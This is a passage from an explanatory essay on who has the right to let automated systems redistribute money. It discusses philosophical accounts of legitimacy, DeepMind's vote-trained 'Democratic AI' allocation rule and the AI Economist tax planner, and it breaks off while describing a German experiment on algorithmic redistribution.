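# Who decides what an automated system gives away: legitimacy and contestation in AI-directed redistribution

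## What gives anyone the right to redistribute

Redistribution means moving money or other resources from some people to others, or withdrawing what people were due to receive. Governments do most of it, through taxes, pensions, benefits and grants. For a long time, officials used paper files and interviews to decide who would get what. Much of that work now runs through automated decision systems, software that makes or largely determines decisions about people. Some of these systems follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from past data. More recently, companies have begun offering AI agents, which act by themselves to carry out a task, and some agents can spend money.

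Anyone who can stop a payment that someone lives on has power over that person. Legitimacy is the moral right to hold and use such power, which is separate from using it well. Philosophers have long debated what gives the state this right, asking, for example, why a parliament may tax people who voted against the tax. The same question arises for the agency that buys benefits software and the firm that writes it.

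### A cut to a disability payment

Suppose a woman called Ruth has multiple sclerosis and receives 800 euros a month towards a helper who washes and dresses her. The benefits agency runs her file through a new assessment program, and the payment falls to 500. Ruth might object that 500 euros is too little for someone in her condition, which is a complaint about the outcome. She might object that nobody asked her anything or told her why, which is a complaint about the procedure. Or she might ask what right the agency, or its software supplier, had to set her payment at all.

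Lazar (2024) makes the same distinctions in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, a lecture in political philosophy. He asks what any power is used for, how it is used, and who holds it. He uses "legitimacy" only for fair procedure and calls the right to decide "authority", though he notes that most political philosophers call that right legitimacy.

A decision can satisfy one of these answers and fail another. Imagine that Ruth's health has improved so much that 500 euros covers all the help she needs, but the agency cut the payment without notice and refused to hear her. The outcome is just, but the procedure is unfair. Now imagine that she gets notice, written reasons and a hearing before an impartial tribunal, which correctly applies a scale that parliament set far too low. The lawmakers had the right to decide and the tribunal treated her fairly, but the outcome is unjust because she does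 not have enough help to get dressed.

A missing right to decide is harder to see because everything else can be in order. Suppose the engineers who maintain the agency's payment system notice that money is going to the wrong people. They write a better formula on their own initiative, publish it, invite objections and set up an independent panel for appeals. Ruth receives exactly what she needs. Her neighbour, who now receives less, can find no fault with the amount or the hearing, but can still ask who gave the engineers the authority to decide what people receive.

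Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that you have no right to manage the money of a friend who invests badly and spends on impulse, even if you would manage it better. They also grant that a just aim can excuse the use of a power that nobody should hold. The apartheid government of South Africa was right to enforce the law against murder, though it had no right to rule. Lazar's example is the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but its power comes from Facebook's own decision to create it.

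Lazar argues that power can be objectionable even when it is used well, because it changes a relationship before anybody abuses it. If A can stop B's payment, B lives with the risk that A will do so wrongly, and the two no longer stand as equals. If A can do this to everyone in a community, the community does not govern itself. A's good intentions reduce the risk, but they don't restore equality or self-government. Lazar makes an exception for grave and urgent threats, where unaccountable power may be the only way to avert disaster. He thinks such emergencies are rare, and even in them the objection is outweighed rather than answered. Other philosophers hold that no objection remains once a power does better than every feasible alternative. Whether better outcomes can replace authorisation in this way is still disputed.

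There is a similar dispute about why fair procedure matters. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, contrast two views. On the outcome-based view, a hearing matters because it catches mistakes. On the relational view, which they defend, it also matters because it treats the person as an equal whose account of her own life deserves attention, even if the decision stays the same. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between three kinds of procedure. Some guarantee the right result, as when the person who cuts the cake takes the last piece. Others, such as a fair bet, have no right result apart from what the procedure produces. In a criminal trial there is a right result, since the defendant either did it or did not, but no method is sure to find it. Disability assessment resembles the trial, because there is a fact about how much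 help Ruth needs and every way of establishing it sometimes fails. If a program failed less often than a hearing, the outcome-based view would let the agency drop the hearing, but on the relational view Ruth would still lose the chance to be heard as an equal.

### Rightful power and the belief in it

Ruth's neighbours may all be wrong in thinking that the agency had the right to make the cut. The German sociologist Max Weber based his account of authority on the idea that people obey because they believe that those in command hold their position rightfully. Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* lists the sources he gave for this belief as tradition, the charisma of a ruler and the rationality of law. Weber was describing perceived legitimacy, which is a fact about opinion that a survey can measure. Normative legitimacy depends on whether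 the holder of a power meets the conditions that make it morally permissible, whatever people believe.

Stone and Mittelstadt complain that research on automated systems confuses being seen as legitimate with being legitimate. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They argue that the gap between perceived and actual legitimacy is likely to be wider with software, because people stop re-examining institutions they deal with every day, calculated results look objective, and the owners of many systems keep the workings secret. Public approval of a benefits program is therefore poor evidence that anyone had the right to run it.

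Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, focuses on perceived legitimacy, which he defines as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holders use it rightfully. He wants regulators to pursue it separately from alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems aim at the right objectives and behave safely. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full political crisis. His evidence is social media, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise while the public increasingly asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. He attributes such distrust partly to opacity, which arises because some models are too complex for people to follow and some owners hide the details as trade secrets. He also blames private firms that make rules for the public without a public mandate, and agencies whose automation weakens explanation, participation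 and review. He proposes making the rules in institutions that the public already recognises, publishing them in a form that ordinary people can learn, and guaranteeing a second look by someone impartial.

Abiri cites evidence that shows why belief cannot settle the moral question. In research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, Chinese respondents thought a policy more legitimate when it had the bare form of law, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This held even for censorship of online speech, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri calls public, stable and consistently applied rules "thin" legality and warns that organisations can use them for "legitimacy-washing". His "thick" legality adds public authorship, reasons and the chance to object.

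Public belief still matters in practice, because a benefits programme that most people consider wrong will not last and, as Stone and Mittelstadt point out, the fear of losing public support can push decision-makers to behave better. But we still need to know what that belief ought to be about, and political philosophy has offered several answers.

### Consent

If Ruth had agreed to the agency's power over her payment, she would have freely given it that power, and it would need little further justification. Much of private life works this way. A contract gives a bank or an employer powers it would otherwise lack. Consent counts only if the person knows what she is agreeing to and has a reasonable alternative.

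Stone and Mittelstadt find that automated systems tend to fail both conditions for consent, that people are informed and that they have alternatives. People often do not know that a program is assessing them, so they cannot consent to it. If they do know, the workings may be secret or too technical for them to understand. Explaining the model alone would not be enough, since the data behind it and the way the agency uses its results also matter. Better disclosure could fix some of this, but the lack of alternatives is harder to fix. Only one agency pays disability benefit, and in other fields every provider may use similar software, or the one that does not may be too far away. Poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so they would most often be the ones subject to systems that are illegitimate by a consent standard. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best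 support systems with low stakes. The stakes in public benefits are very high, because people claim them when they need the money.

Most citizens never agreed to their government either. As Rubel and colleagues explain, philosophers have long responded by asking what reasonable people could agree to, rather than whether anyone actually agreed.

### Public reason

Rawls gave this idea its best-known form. Under his liberal principle of legitimacy, political power is rightful when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens, regarded as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to accept on grounds they share. These grounds, called public reasons, draw on common sense and uncontroversial science and exclude any one religion or complete philosophy of life. An official may tell Ruth that people with greater needs come first, but not that illness is a punishment for sin,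 because citizens who reject his theology have no reason to accept decisions he bases on it.

The principle assumes that thoughtful people will always disagree about religion and the good life. Because the state forces everyone to comply, it owes each person a justification they can accept without first changing those beliefs. Reuben Binns, who works on the ethics of algorithms, proposed in 2018 that operators of automated systems should meet the same standard.

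Stone and Mittelstadt think this stretches public reason too far. Rawls confined it to constitutional essentials, such as basic liberties and the roles of the main institutions, because he expected shared grounds to yield an answer only there. The builders of a benefits program face much smaller questions. Their program will sometimes refuse people who need help (an exclusion error) and sometimes pay people who don't (an inclusion error). Making a given program's threshold stricter reduces inclusion errors but increases exclusion errors. The idea of equal citizenship doesn't settle how many people like Ruth should go without help to stop one false claim, and reasonable people will give different numbers. Stone and Mittelstadt make the same argument about software that predicts reoffending.

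Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions for systems important enough to belong to the basic structure of society, and for groups whose members already agree on a great deal. A national benefits system might well qualify under the first exception, but public reasons would then be available for its main principles and still not for the threshold. The public reason account is better at ruling things out, and Stone and Mittelstadt would keep it for the constitutional framework within which a legislature works.

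### Democratic authorisation

The democratic account starts from a different objection to power, which is that some people decide for others. A limit on freedom cannot be the whole objection, because people's interests clash in any society and somebody's freedom gives way. If each person has equal influence over the decision, the losers have not submitted to a superior. Rubel and colleagues report the philosopher Philip Pettit's "tough luck" test, under which power is legitimate when people whose preferences lose can put the loss down to bad luck. Ruth could see a cut that way if a majority adopted it after she had her say, but hardly if it came from a supplier's private formula.

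Stone and Mittelstadt regard this as the most promising foundation for automated systems, and they defend it against several objections. One is that millions of people cannot vote on every detail, and representatives have more influence than the people who elect them. Following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, they answer that voters should choose their representatives, bind them to the policies they campaigned on, and be able to contest what they do in office. Another objection is that voters know little about software. They compare this to insurance, where legislators and regulators license insurers and forbid discrimination but let the companies set individual premiums. A legislature could likewise decide what a benefits program may do and let specialists work out how. The last objection is that the rich have more political influence than the poor in every existing democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt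 accept this and conclude that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democratic decision confers some legitimacy, though a badly unequal one may confer none.

Authorisation does not guarantee good results, and an authorised cut may still be cruel. Rubel and colleagues hold that some policies are so harmful, or so damaging to democracy, that no vote can make them legitimate. They also think strong evidence that a policy is good can make up for weaker democratic support, but Stone and Mittelstadt do not.

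*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that helps show whether people want a say for its own sake or to direct the money. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with a rule that took account of their votes. The more influence a rule gave them, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most also believed, correctly, that other participants would vote for recipients they found acceptable, and Engel and his co-authors concluded that people were buying influence mainly to get the money where they wanted it. The participants were mostly students, and the sums were small. The case for equal influence does not depend on why people want a vote, because someone who wants one only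 to direct the money still has a complaint if everyone else has a vote and she does not.

### Does software need a mandate of its own?

Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a power which is already legitimate needs no second authorisation, so an agency that parliament has authorised to pay disability benefits may not need new authority just to change its tools. But they argue that automation often creates a new power relation, either because a new party makes decisions or because an old party can make decisions of a different kind. They cite COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants for risk. Its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state, and judges began to rely on scores they could not fully explain. On their view, each of these changes needs its own authorisation.

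In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) argues that wider public participation in the governance of AI does not answer any real demand for legitimation, duplicates existing institutions, and uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice. By Stone and Mittelstadt's account, he reasons that AI operates inside systems that were already coercive and does not make the coercion more pervasive. They reply that a new party to a coercive relation needs a right of its own, even if the person being coerced feels no extra pressure.

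Much depends on what the software does. If the program multiplies Ruth's approved hours by a rate set by regulation, the agency is exercising its old power faster, and Himmelreich seems right. If the supplier chose which of her answers count and how heavily, the supplier is now making disability policy. Himmelreich could respond that the supplier works under contract to an agency that answers to parliament, which is a good response wherever the agency understood and approved those choices. The two sides differ less in practice than their titles suggest. Himmelreich wants to make administration more democratic, and Stone and Mittelstadt cite him with approval when they propose to work through existing legislatures and regulators.

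Another question is whose power an automated system exercises. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a personal assistant that will not let its user buy meat. If this is coercion, the coercers are the people who set the software's restrictions, and the software is only the means. According to the paper, anyone who argues from coercion to democracy must show that software can coerce, that the coercion would be unjustified, that democratic procedures would justify it, and that rule by experts could not. Lazar agrees that designers and operators hold power through their systems, but he adds that an AI system itself exercises power when its makers could neither foresee nor control its decisions, though he does not mean that it is morally responsible. This matters for authorisation because a legislature that authorises a supplier has not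 thereby considered decisions that the supplier could not predict.

### From a statute to a payment

German constitutional law is unusually clear about how public authority must derive from voters. As Engel describes it, voters delegate power to parliament, and any interference with freedom or property needs an explicit basis in a statute. The official who acts must also have been appointed with the consent of a government that parliament put in office. Both the rules and the appointments behind Ruth's letter should therefore trace back to the voters. Private bodies may exercise delegated powers, but only with a specific justification such as superior expertise.

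Countries arrange the steps differently. In a typical disability programme they would look something like this:

| Step | Who usually decides | What they settle for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Elected legislators | People who cannot manage daily life without help receive a payment |
| Regulation | Ministers and civil servants | Which activities count, such as washing, dressing and eating |
| Budget | Elected legislators, often on figures from a finance ministry | How much money there is for all claimants together |
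| Eligibility rule | Agency staff, sometimes with consultants | How many points each difficulty earns, and how many points earn 800 euros |
| Code | Programmers, often at a private supplier, or a program that learns from past cases | How to treat a blank answer or a condition that varies |
| Individual decision | An assessor, a caseworker, the software or some mixture | What goes into her file, and whether anyone checks the result |

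Elected officials appear at only two of the six steps. The lower steps look technical, but they include some policy decisions. Suppose the eligibility rule gives points to anyone who needs help "on most days". The symptoms of multiple sclerosis can come and go, so a programmer must decide whether to count days over a week or over a year, and Ruth may qualify under one method but not the other. If she leaves a question blank, the easiest code to write treats the blank as "no difficulty". That line of code can cost her 300 euros a month without any minister having heard of it. A system that learns from past awards may have no such line, because its weights come from the habits of earlier caseworkers.

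Delegation of this kind does not by itself break the mandate. No parliament could foresee every blank answer, and under the insurance model it does not have to. Delegation becomes a problem when a low-level choice decides who gets paid and nobody higher up knows about it or can reverse it.

### What an elected body has, and the reply

A legislature that wants to cut disability payments has to argue for the cut in public, where Ruth and her allies can answer. It votes on a general rule for everyone in a given condition, and its members or their families may one day come under that rule. If the rule turns out badly, the legislature can repeal it, and if it refuses, voters can remove its members. An unaccountable system may lack all of these checks. Its designers can settle the criteria in private and change them overnight. It may weigh hundreds of details, so that no two claimants fall under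 a rule either of them could state. Even if the designers meant well, Ruth cannot vote them out.

Defenders of automation fairly ask why software should be held to a standard that people do not meet. Legislators vote for budgets they have not read. Caseworkers have prejudices and bad days, and claimants cannot observe their reasoning. Engel, though not enthusiastic about government by machine, concedes that an individual voter cannot verify her influence on parliament, let alone on a particular decision, so in practice citizens rely on trust.

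The reply that officials are also biased and secretive is strong against anyone who thinks human decisions are fair because humans make them, but weaker on who has the right to decide. A judge who takes bribes should lose his post, but a clever spectator does not gain the right to fill it. Similarly, bias and secrecy are reasons to correct or replace officials, but they do not entitle a software supplier to decide instead. They do weaken the mandate that officials pass on. If disabled people have almost no influence on a legislature, its authority to cut their payments is weak, whether a clerk or a program carries out the cut.

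Software could even be more open to scrutiny than a caseworker. An agency can run its program on ten thousand invented claimants and publish the results, which it cannot do with a caseworker, though this helps Ruth only if the agency owes her reasons and access to the rule. But software can also do harm on a larger scale. A prejudiced caseworker harms the people in her own files, while a mistake in the code affects every claimant whose case fits it, perhaps all at once. Ruth can ask a supervisor to overrule the caseworker, but whether anyone has the power to overrule the program depends on how the agency set it up.

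## A redistribution rule designed by AI and put to a vote

Officials usually write the rules of a benefits programme first and automate them afterwards. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and three British universities instead had a machine-learning system devise a rule for sharing out money, then asked people who had played an online game under that rule to vote on it. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system's rule won more votes than several well-known rivals. Because the setting was a game with small sums, we can calculate what each rule pays and to whom. We can also separate the choices the voters made from those the researchers had already made for them.

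### One round of the game

At the start of every round, each of four players receives an endowment of coins. One player always gets 10, and the other three all get the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the group. A random draw assigns these positions, and the endowments stay the same for the whole session. Each player privately chooses how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common pool. Kept coins do not grow, but the pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and a rule then divides it among the four players.

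Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2. The rich player puts in 5 coins and each poor player puts in both of hers. The pool of 11 grows to 17.6. Koster and colleagues compared three ways of dividing it:

| Rule | Basis of the payout | Rich player's payout | Each poor player's payout | Rich player's total | Each poor player's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
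| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of endowment contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The rich player's totals include the 5 coins he kept. The last rule uses the fraction of their coins that each player gave. He gave half and the others gave everything, so the fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. They add up to 3.5, and he receives 0.5/3.5 of the pool.

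The three rules differ on who gave the most. A libertarian following Robert Nozick would say that the rich player did, because he put in 5 coins, and that he is entitled to what those coins produced. Liberal egalitarians such as Ronald Dworkin hold people responsible for their choices but not for their luck. On their view the rich player gave the least, since he had 10 coins only because of a draw and kept half of them. A strict egalitarian doesn't think it matters who gave the most. Measuring the round further wouldn't settle the disagreement, so a programmer who codes one of these rules is choosing a theory of fairness, perhaps without knowing it.

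The rule also affects how much people contribute. Under equal shares, each coin put in the pool becomes 1.6 coins, but only 0.4 comes back to the giver, so everyone does better by keeping their coins. In the first experiment, with 756 participants, contributions under this rule fell over ten rounds. Under the libertarian rule, each coin returns 1.6 to its giver, and contributions rose. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poor players quickly learned to contribute, but the rich player did not, because he would get back only 6.4 coins even if he put in all 10 and the others put in everything they had. A popular rule therefore has to keep the rich player contributing without letting him take most of the proceeds.

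### Training a system to win votes

There are endless possible rules besides these three. To search some of them, the researchers wrote a formula with two adjustable numbers, *v* and *w*, each between 0 and 1:

payout = *v* × *R* + (1 − *v*) × *A*

*A* depends on the number of coins contributed, and *R* on the fraction of endowment contributed, scaled so that the payouts add up to the pool. Within each part, *w* is the weight on the player's own contribution, and the remaining weight goes to the average of the other three. Setting *w* to 1 and *v* to 0 gives the libertarian rule, setting both to 1 gives the liberal egalitarian rule, and setting *w* to one quarter gives equal shares.

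Testing thousands of rules on paid volunteers would have taken too long, so the team built simulated players. These were neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, trained on records of earlier human games. Each network was given data on what every player had, gave and received in a round, and predicted how much one player would contribute in the next.

The simulated players also had to vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much each rule had paid her relative to her endowment, so the researchers based the probability of a vote for one rule over another on the difference between those two ratios. Under their formula, if one rule pays a player one more coin over a whole game, the chance that she votes for it rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent if her endowment is 2, but only to about 53 per cent if it is 10.

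They then trained another network to design the rule. In each round it received the four endowments, the four contributions and the ratios between them, and divided the pool into four shares. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself to raise a score, in this case the number of simulated votes it won against the liberal egalitarian rule. That rule had been the strongest in a tournament among the rules in the formula. Training took about ten million simulated games. The researchers tested the result on new human players, used their data to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

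The researchers deliberately gave the rule-designing network no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not build up a record of any individual, and people could describe the finished rule in a sentence or two.

### What the system learned, and how people voted

The learned rule pays people roughly according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, as the liberal egalitarian rule does, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. In the round above, the rich player is right at that threshold. Koster and colleagues describe the rule as a mixture of ideas from across the political spectrum, since it compensates people who start with less and penalizes free riders.

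Each participant played ten practice rounds with equal shares and then ten rounds under each of two rival rules. Nobody explained the rules, so the players had to work them out from their payouts. They then voted on which rule to use for four more paid rounds. The learned rule took 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal shares and 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule.

The AI-designed rule won only 54.5 per cent of the vote overall against the liberal egalitarian rule, which philosophers had already described. Its lead depended on the endowments. It won 64.5 per cent when everyone started equal and 54.5 per cent under moderate inequality. Under the most unequal endowments, where the question of redistribution was most pressing, it won 47.4 per cent, which is not reliably different from a tie.

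To test whether the human data had mattered, the team trained a second system on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. With unequal endowments, it learned to pay the three poor players, who held three of the four votes, and neglect the rich one. Real rich players stopped contributing, so the pool shrank and the poor players lost out as well. Overall, 57.2 per cent of participants preferred the rule trained on imitations of real people.

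In the last experiment, the researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the pool and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New players preferred the learned rule to these human referees by 62.4 per cent to 37.6. The referees had been too reluctant to penalise the rich player and had given the poor players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. They had far less practice than the system, which had trained on ten million games, but they had a lifetime of dealing with other people and, unlike the system, could take earlier rounds into account.

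### When researchers choose the goal

Koster and colleagues argue that training on votes relieves AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, of having to choose an objective. In an earlier project, researchers did choose the objective. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates a small economy in which software workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Some workers earn more per house than others. At the start of every simulated year, a software planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue is shared equally among the workers. Through reinforcement learning, the workers learn to get the most income after tax for the least effort, and the planner learns to raise social welfare.

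The researchers supplied two definitions of social welfare. One adds up the workers' wellbeing but weights each worker by the inverse of her income, so someone with a quarter of another's income counts four times as much. The other multiplies productivity (the sum of all incomes) by equality, which runs from 0 when one person has everything to 1 when everybody has the same.

The four players above end the round with 22.6 coins between them whichever rule divides the pool. With one rich player and three equally poor ones, equality is 1 − (gap between rich and poor ÷ total). Multiplying equality by the total therefore gives the total minus the gap, which is exactly four times what each poor player holds, because the rich player's coins cancel out. The product is 22.6 − 5 = 17.6 under equal shares, 12.8 under the libertarian rule and 20.1 under the liberal egalitarian one. A researcher who adopts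 this measure has ranked the three rules for this round before any training starts, while one who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer any of them.

Zheng and colleagues first checked their method in a simpler economy, for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had worked out the best taxes mathematically, and the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the trading economy with four workers, the planner scored more than 8 per cent above Saez's formula on weighted wellbeing and more than 12 per cent above it on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent respectively. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16 per cent improvement in the balance of equality and productivity. It also reported a test on people recruited online, in which the balance was only about as good as under Saez's formula but weighted wellbeing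 was higher.

The choice of measure also changed the ranking of ordinary tax systems. Saez's formula always scored higher than a simplified version of the US federal income tax on weighted wellbeing, but the federal tax often scored higher on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same warning about the planner's results, and adds that they assume people respond to taxes only in ways the simulation includes.

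*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several members of the DeepMind team, points out that the original planner's rates exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. David Parkes, who co-wrote the review, also worked on the AI Economist.

More recent projects use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as the planner. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the model proposes changes to the US federal tax brackets after each simulated year and reaches about the same welfare as Saez's formula. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a better outcome than Saez's formula, also in simulation. Neither result shows whether a legislature should adopt the planner's objective.

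Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later version of the voting method that starts from a random rule, collects human votes, trains a better rule on imitations of those voters, and then repeats the cycle. With this version, researchers don't have to guess which rival rules to train against. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a common resource that runs out if people take from it and give too little back. Their system gave generously when resources were plentiful and temporarily gave less to people who had not reciprocated. The team analysed it and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain, which worked about as well and was more popular with players. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning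 in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines the same problem for people who share resources only with their neighbours in a network, where a rule may need to treat a well-connected pool differently from an isolated one.

Even with these improvements, the researchers make many of the decisions. They decide what the game is about and who plays it, give each player one vote, and treat a rule that wins more votes as a better rule. Someone still has to choose the objective, although training on votes makes that choice easier to defend.

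### Does a better result confer a right to decide?

If the learned rule had won every contest by a wide margin and left everyone better off, some people would say that was a reason to use it to redistribute real money. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. A government has input legitimacy when its decisions follow from what citizens want, and output legitimacy when its decisions solve their common problems.

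There is a serious argument for justifying algorithms by their results. Voters can't foresee what a change in a tax bracket will do, and majorities sometimes choose policies that defeat their own aims or violate other people's rights. Software could show them the likely effects of each option, and might find one that served their aims better than any they would choose unaided. Rejecting that option because software found it would mean accepting worse lives for the sake of a procedure. If the option paid for enough help to get Ruth dressed every morning, she might think the procedure a poor reason to go without. Democracies already accept something similar when they leave interest rates to a central bank.

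But a central bank works under a statute that parliament can change. Careful defenders of output legitimacy similarly ask that parliament choose which questions software may settle, and that citizens be able to understand in outline how it works and challenge its results. These conditions make the position much more attractive, but they do so by reintroducing input legitimacy. The software's authority then comes from parliament, and its good results are parliament's reason for delegating.

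The philosopher David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) gives the best-known objection to the purely outcome-based view. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he asks them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The friend who invests badly in Stone and Mittelstadt's example could ask the same of anyone who tried to take over his money. Like Rawls, Estlund holds that power must be justifiable to all reasonable people, and they will disagree about who the experts are.

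With redistribution, people will also disagree about what the experts are expert in. DeepMind's system was good at winning votes, and the AI Economist was good at raising two scores. Someone who agrees with Nozick will deny that the votes or the scores measure justice, so a higher score gives him no reason to change his mind. Anyone who claims that a rule produced a better outcome has already assumed an answer to the question he and his opponents disagree about, which is what makes a distribution just.

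Estlund still thinks results matter. He argues that if only equal influence mattered, a coin toss would be as good as an election, because it gives everyone the same influence, namely none. In his view, democratic decisions bind people partly because democratic procedures tend to do better than chance, which people can recognise from any reasonable point of view. Being right on one occasion, however, does not give anyone power over others.

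His objection is also weaker when no one disputes the aim. If parliament has set Ruth's payment at 800 euros and a program pays it more reliably than a clerk does, hardly anyone could reasonably complain, but that reliability would not entitle the program's makers to set the amount.

### Majorities, and minorities with nothing to withhold

A defender of Democratic AI can answer Estlund that the rule gets its authority from the voters, since the system only proposed it and most people who tried it wanted to keep it. But Koster and colleagues themselves worry that a method that maximises votes may sacrifice the few to the many. They think the danger is less acute in their game because its endowments resemble real distributions of income, in which disadvantaged people outnumber the advantaged. The minority in the game is the player with 10 coins.

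Unlike most vulnerable minorities, that player was protected because the others needed his money. When the second system neglected him, he stopped contributing and everybody suffered, so a rule that ignored him could not stay popular.

Suppose that four players have 10 coins each and put them all in, while a fifth, Ruth, has none because she is too ill to work. The pool grows to 64. A rule that gives her 12 leaves 13 for each of the others, and a rule that gives her nothing leaves them 16 each. If people vote according to their own payouts, she loses four votes to one, and she has no contribution to withdraw in protest. The researchers' voting formula could not calculate her preference, because it divides each player's payout by that player's endowment, and hers is zero.

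Real voters might well be kinder than this, since many people support disability benefits that they never expect to claim. The experiment didn't test this, because every player had at least 2 coins and could contribute if she chose. The penalty for low contributions may have been popular because it seems fair when everyone is able to contribute, but a benefits system that adopted it unchanged would punish people for being ill.

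Koster and colleagues suggest changing the system's objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. This is sensible, but somebody must then decide which minorities count and how many majority votes their protection should outweigh. If the researchers decide, they are again choosing the definition of social welfare, as Zheng and colleagues did. In a constitutional state, the people who drafted and ratified the bill of rights made that decision, and courts apply it. Tacchetti and colleagues mention other remedies, including more sophisticated voting rules, a careful choice of the people consulted, and the selection of representatives by lot, but someone with the authority to do so would have to adopt these too.

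### Preferring a rule and making it law

The votes in the experiment were also a weaker kind of approval than the word "election" suggests. Participants had agreed to take part and knew they were choosing a rule for four more rounds of a game, with total earnings of up to £8. Someone else had selected the two rules they voted on, and they could not amend either or propose a third. They did not know whether a rule came from a person or a program, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players who did know might have preferred a human referee.

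The computer drew the rule for the final rounds at random, with odds equal to each rule's share of the group's four votes, so the majority's choice was not guaranteed to prevail. A player outvoted three to one still had a one in four chance of getting her way. This was good experimental design because it gave nobody a reason to misrepresent her preference. A tax law, however, is certain to apply to the people who voted against it, and it also applies to people who had no vote.

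Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI" for related reasons. They regard the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and think it reduces democracy to finding the most popular policy. They contrast it with three theories of democracy. For the economist Joseph Schumpeter, voters choose leaders in competitive elections, and the leaders govern and then face the voters again. The political scientist Robert Dahl stressed the organisations through which different groups make themselves heard. For Jürgen Habermas and other deliberative democrats, citizens exchange reasons and may change their minds in the process. A system that collects existing preferences and maximises them has no place for competitive elections, organised groups or deliberation.

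The criticism is partly about a word, and Koster and colleagues had already ruled out its most alarming reading by writing that their results do not support "AI government" and that elected representatives should remain responsible for putting policies into effect. Tacchetti and colleagues later conceded that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or leadership. But the objection about deliberation would apply whatever the method was called, because the rich player might have voted differently if one of the poor players could have asked him why he deserved the 10 coins.

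Predicted votes also differ from real ones. During training, nearly all the votes came from simulated players, and the researchers then held real votes to check the result. An agency in a hurry could skip that last step. It might tell Ruth that a model of the electorate had approved the cut to her payment, when nobody had voted on it. Even a perfectly accurate model would show only what people would have chosen, and a parliament can't enact a law without a vote just because the law would have passed.

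Using the method for real policy would also change how people behave. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will train a rule may change it to influence the rule, and that nothing guarantees the process can withstand this. Participants in a game worth a few pounds have little reason to do so, but a trade association would have a strong reason if its members' taxes depended on the result.

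None of this stops a legislature from using such a system to look for ideas. It could publish the rule the system found, hear from the people the rule would affect, amend it and put it to a vote. The DeepMind rule would suit this process because it is short enough to state and argue about. A member of parliament could read that people who contribute less than half will receive almost nothing, think of Ruth, and propose an exemption.

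The AI Economist's taxes would be much harder to debate. In one version of the simulated economy, the planner put its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and just above. Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for them to explain such schedules intuitively. A parliament could still enact one, but its members could not tell someone earning 100 coins why she should pay a higher rate than someone earning 200.

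## Whether people accept a machine that divides their money

The players who voted for DeepMind's rule did not know that a machine had designed it. Other researchers have told people whether a person or a program would divide the money, then asked which they preferred or what they thought of the result. Their findings on perceived legitimacy are mixed. Most students in a German experiment chose an algorithm to redistribute their earnings. Benefit claimants in Britain and America were warier of such programs than other people were, and German readers thought less of the European Union's budget when a computer alone had decided it.

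### A stranger or an algorithm

For *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) ran an online experiment with 212 volunteers from the University of Hamburg, nearly all of them students. Most of the volunteers could get tokens in three ways: a coin toss gave them 100 or nothing, counting the zeros in two grids against the clock gave them up to 200, and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test gave them another 100.

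The tasks stood for luck, effort and talent, and theories of fairness disagree about which of these a person may profit from. An egalitarian would split all the tokens between two players, and a libertarian would split none. A meritocrat would split only the winnings from the coin toss. A "choice egalitarian" would also split the tokens from the puzzle, because people don't choose their talents.

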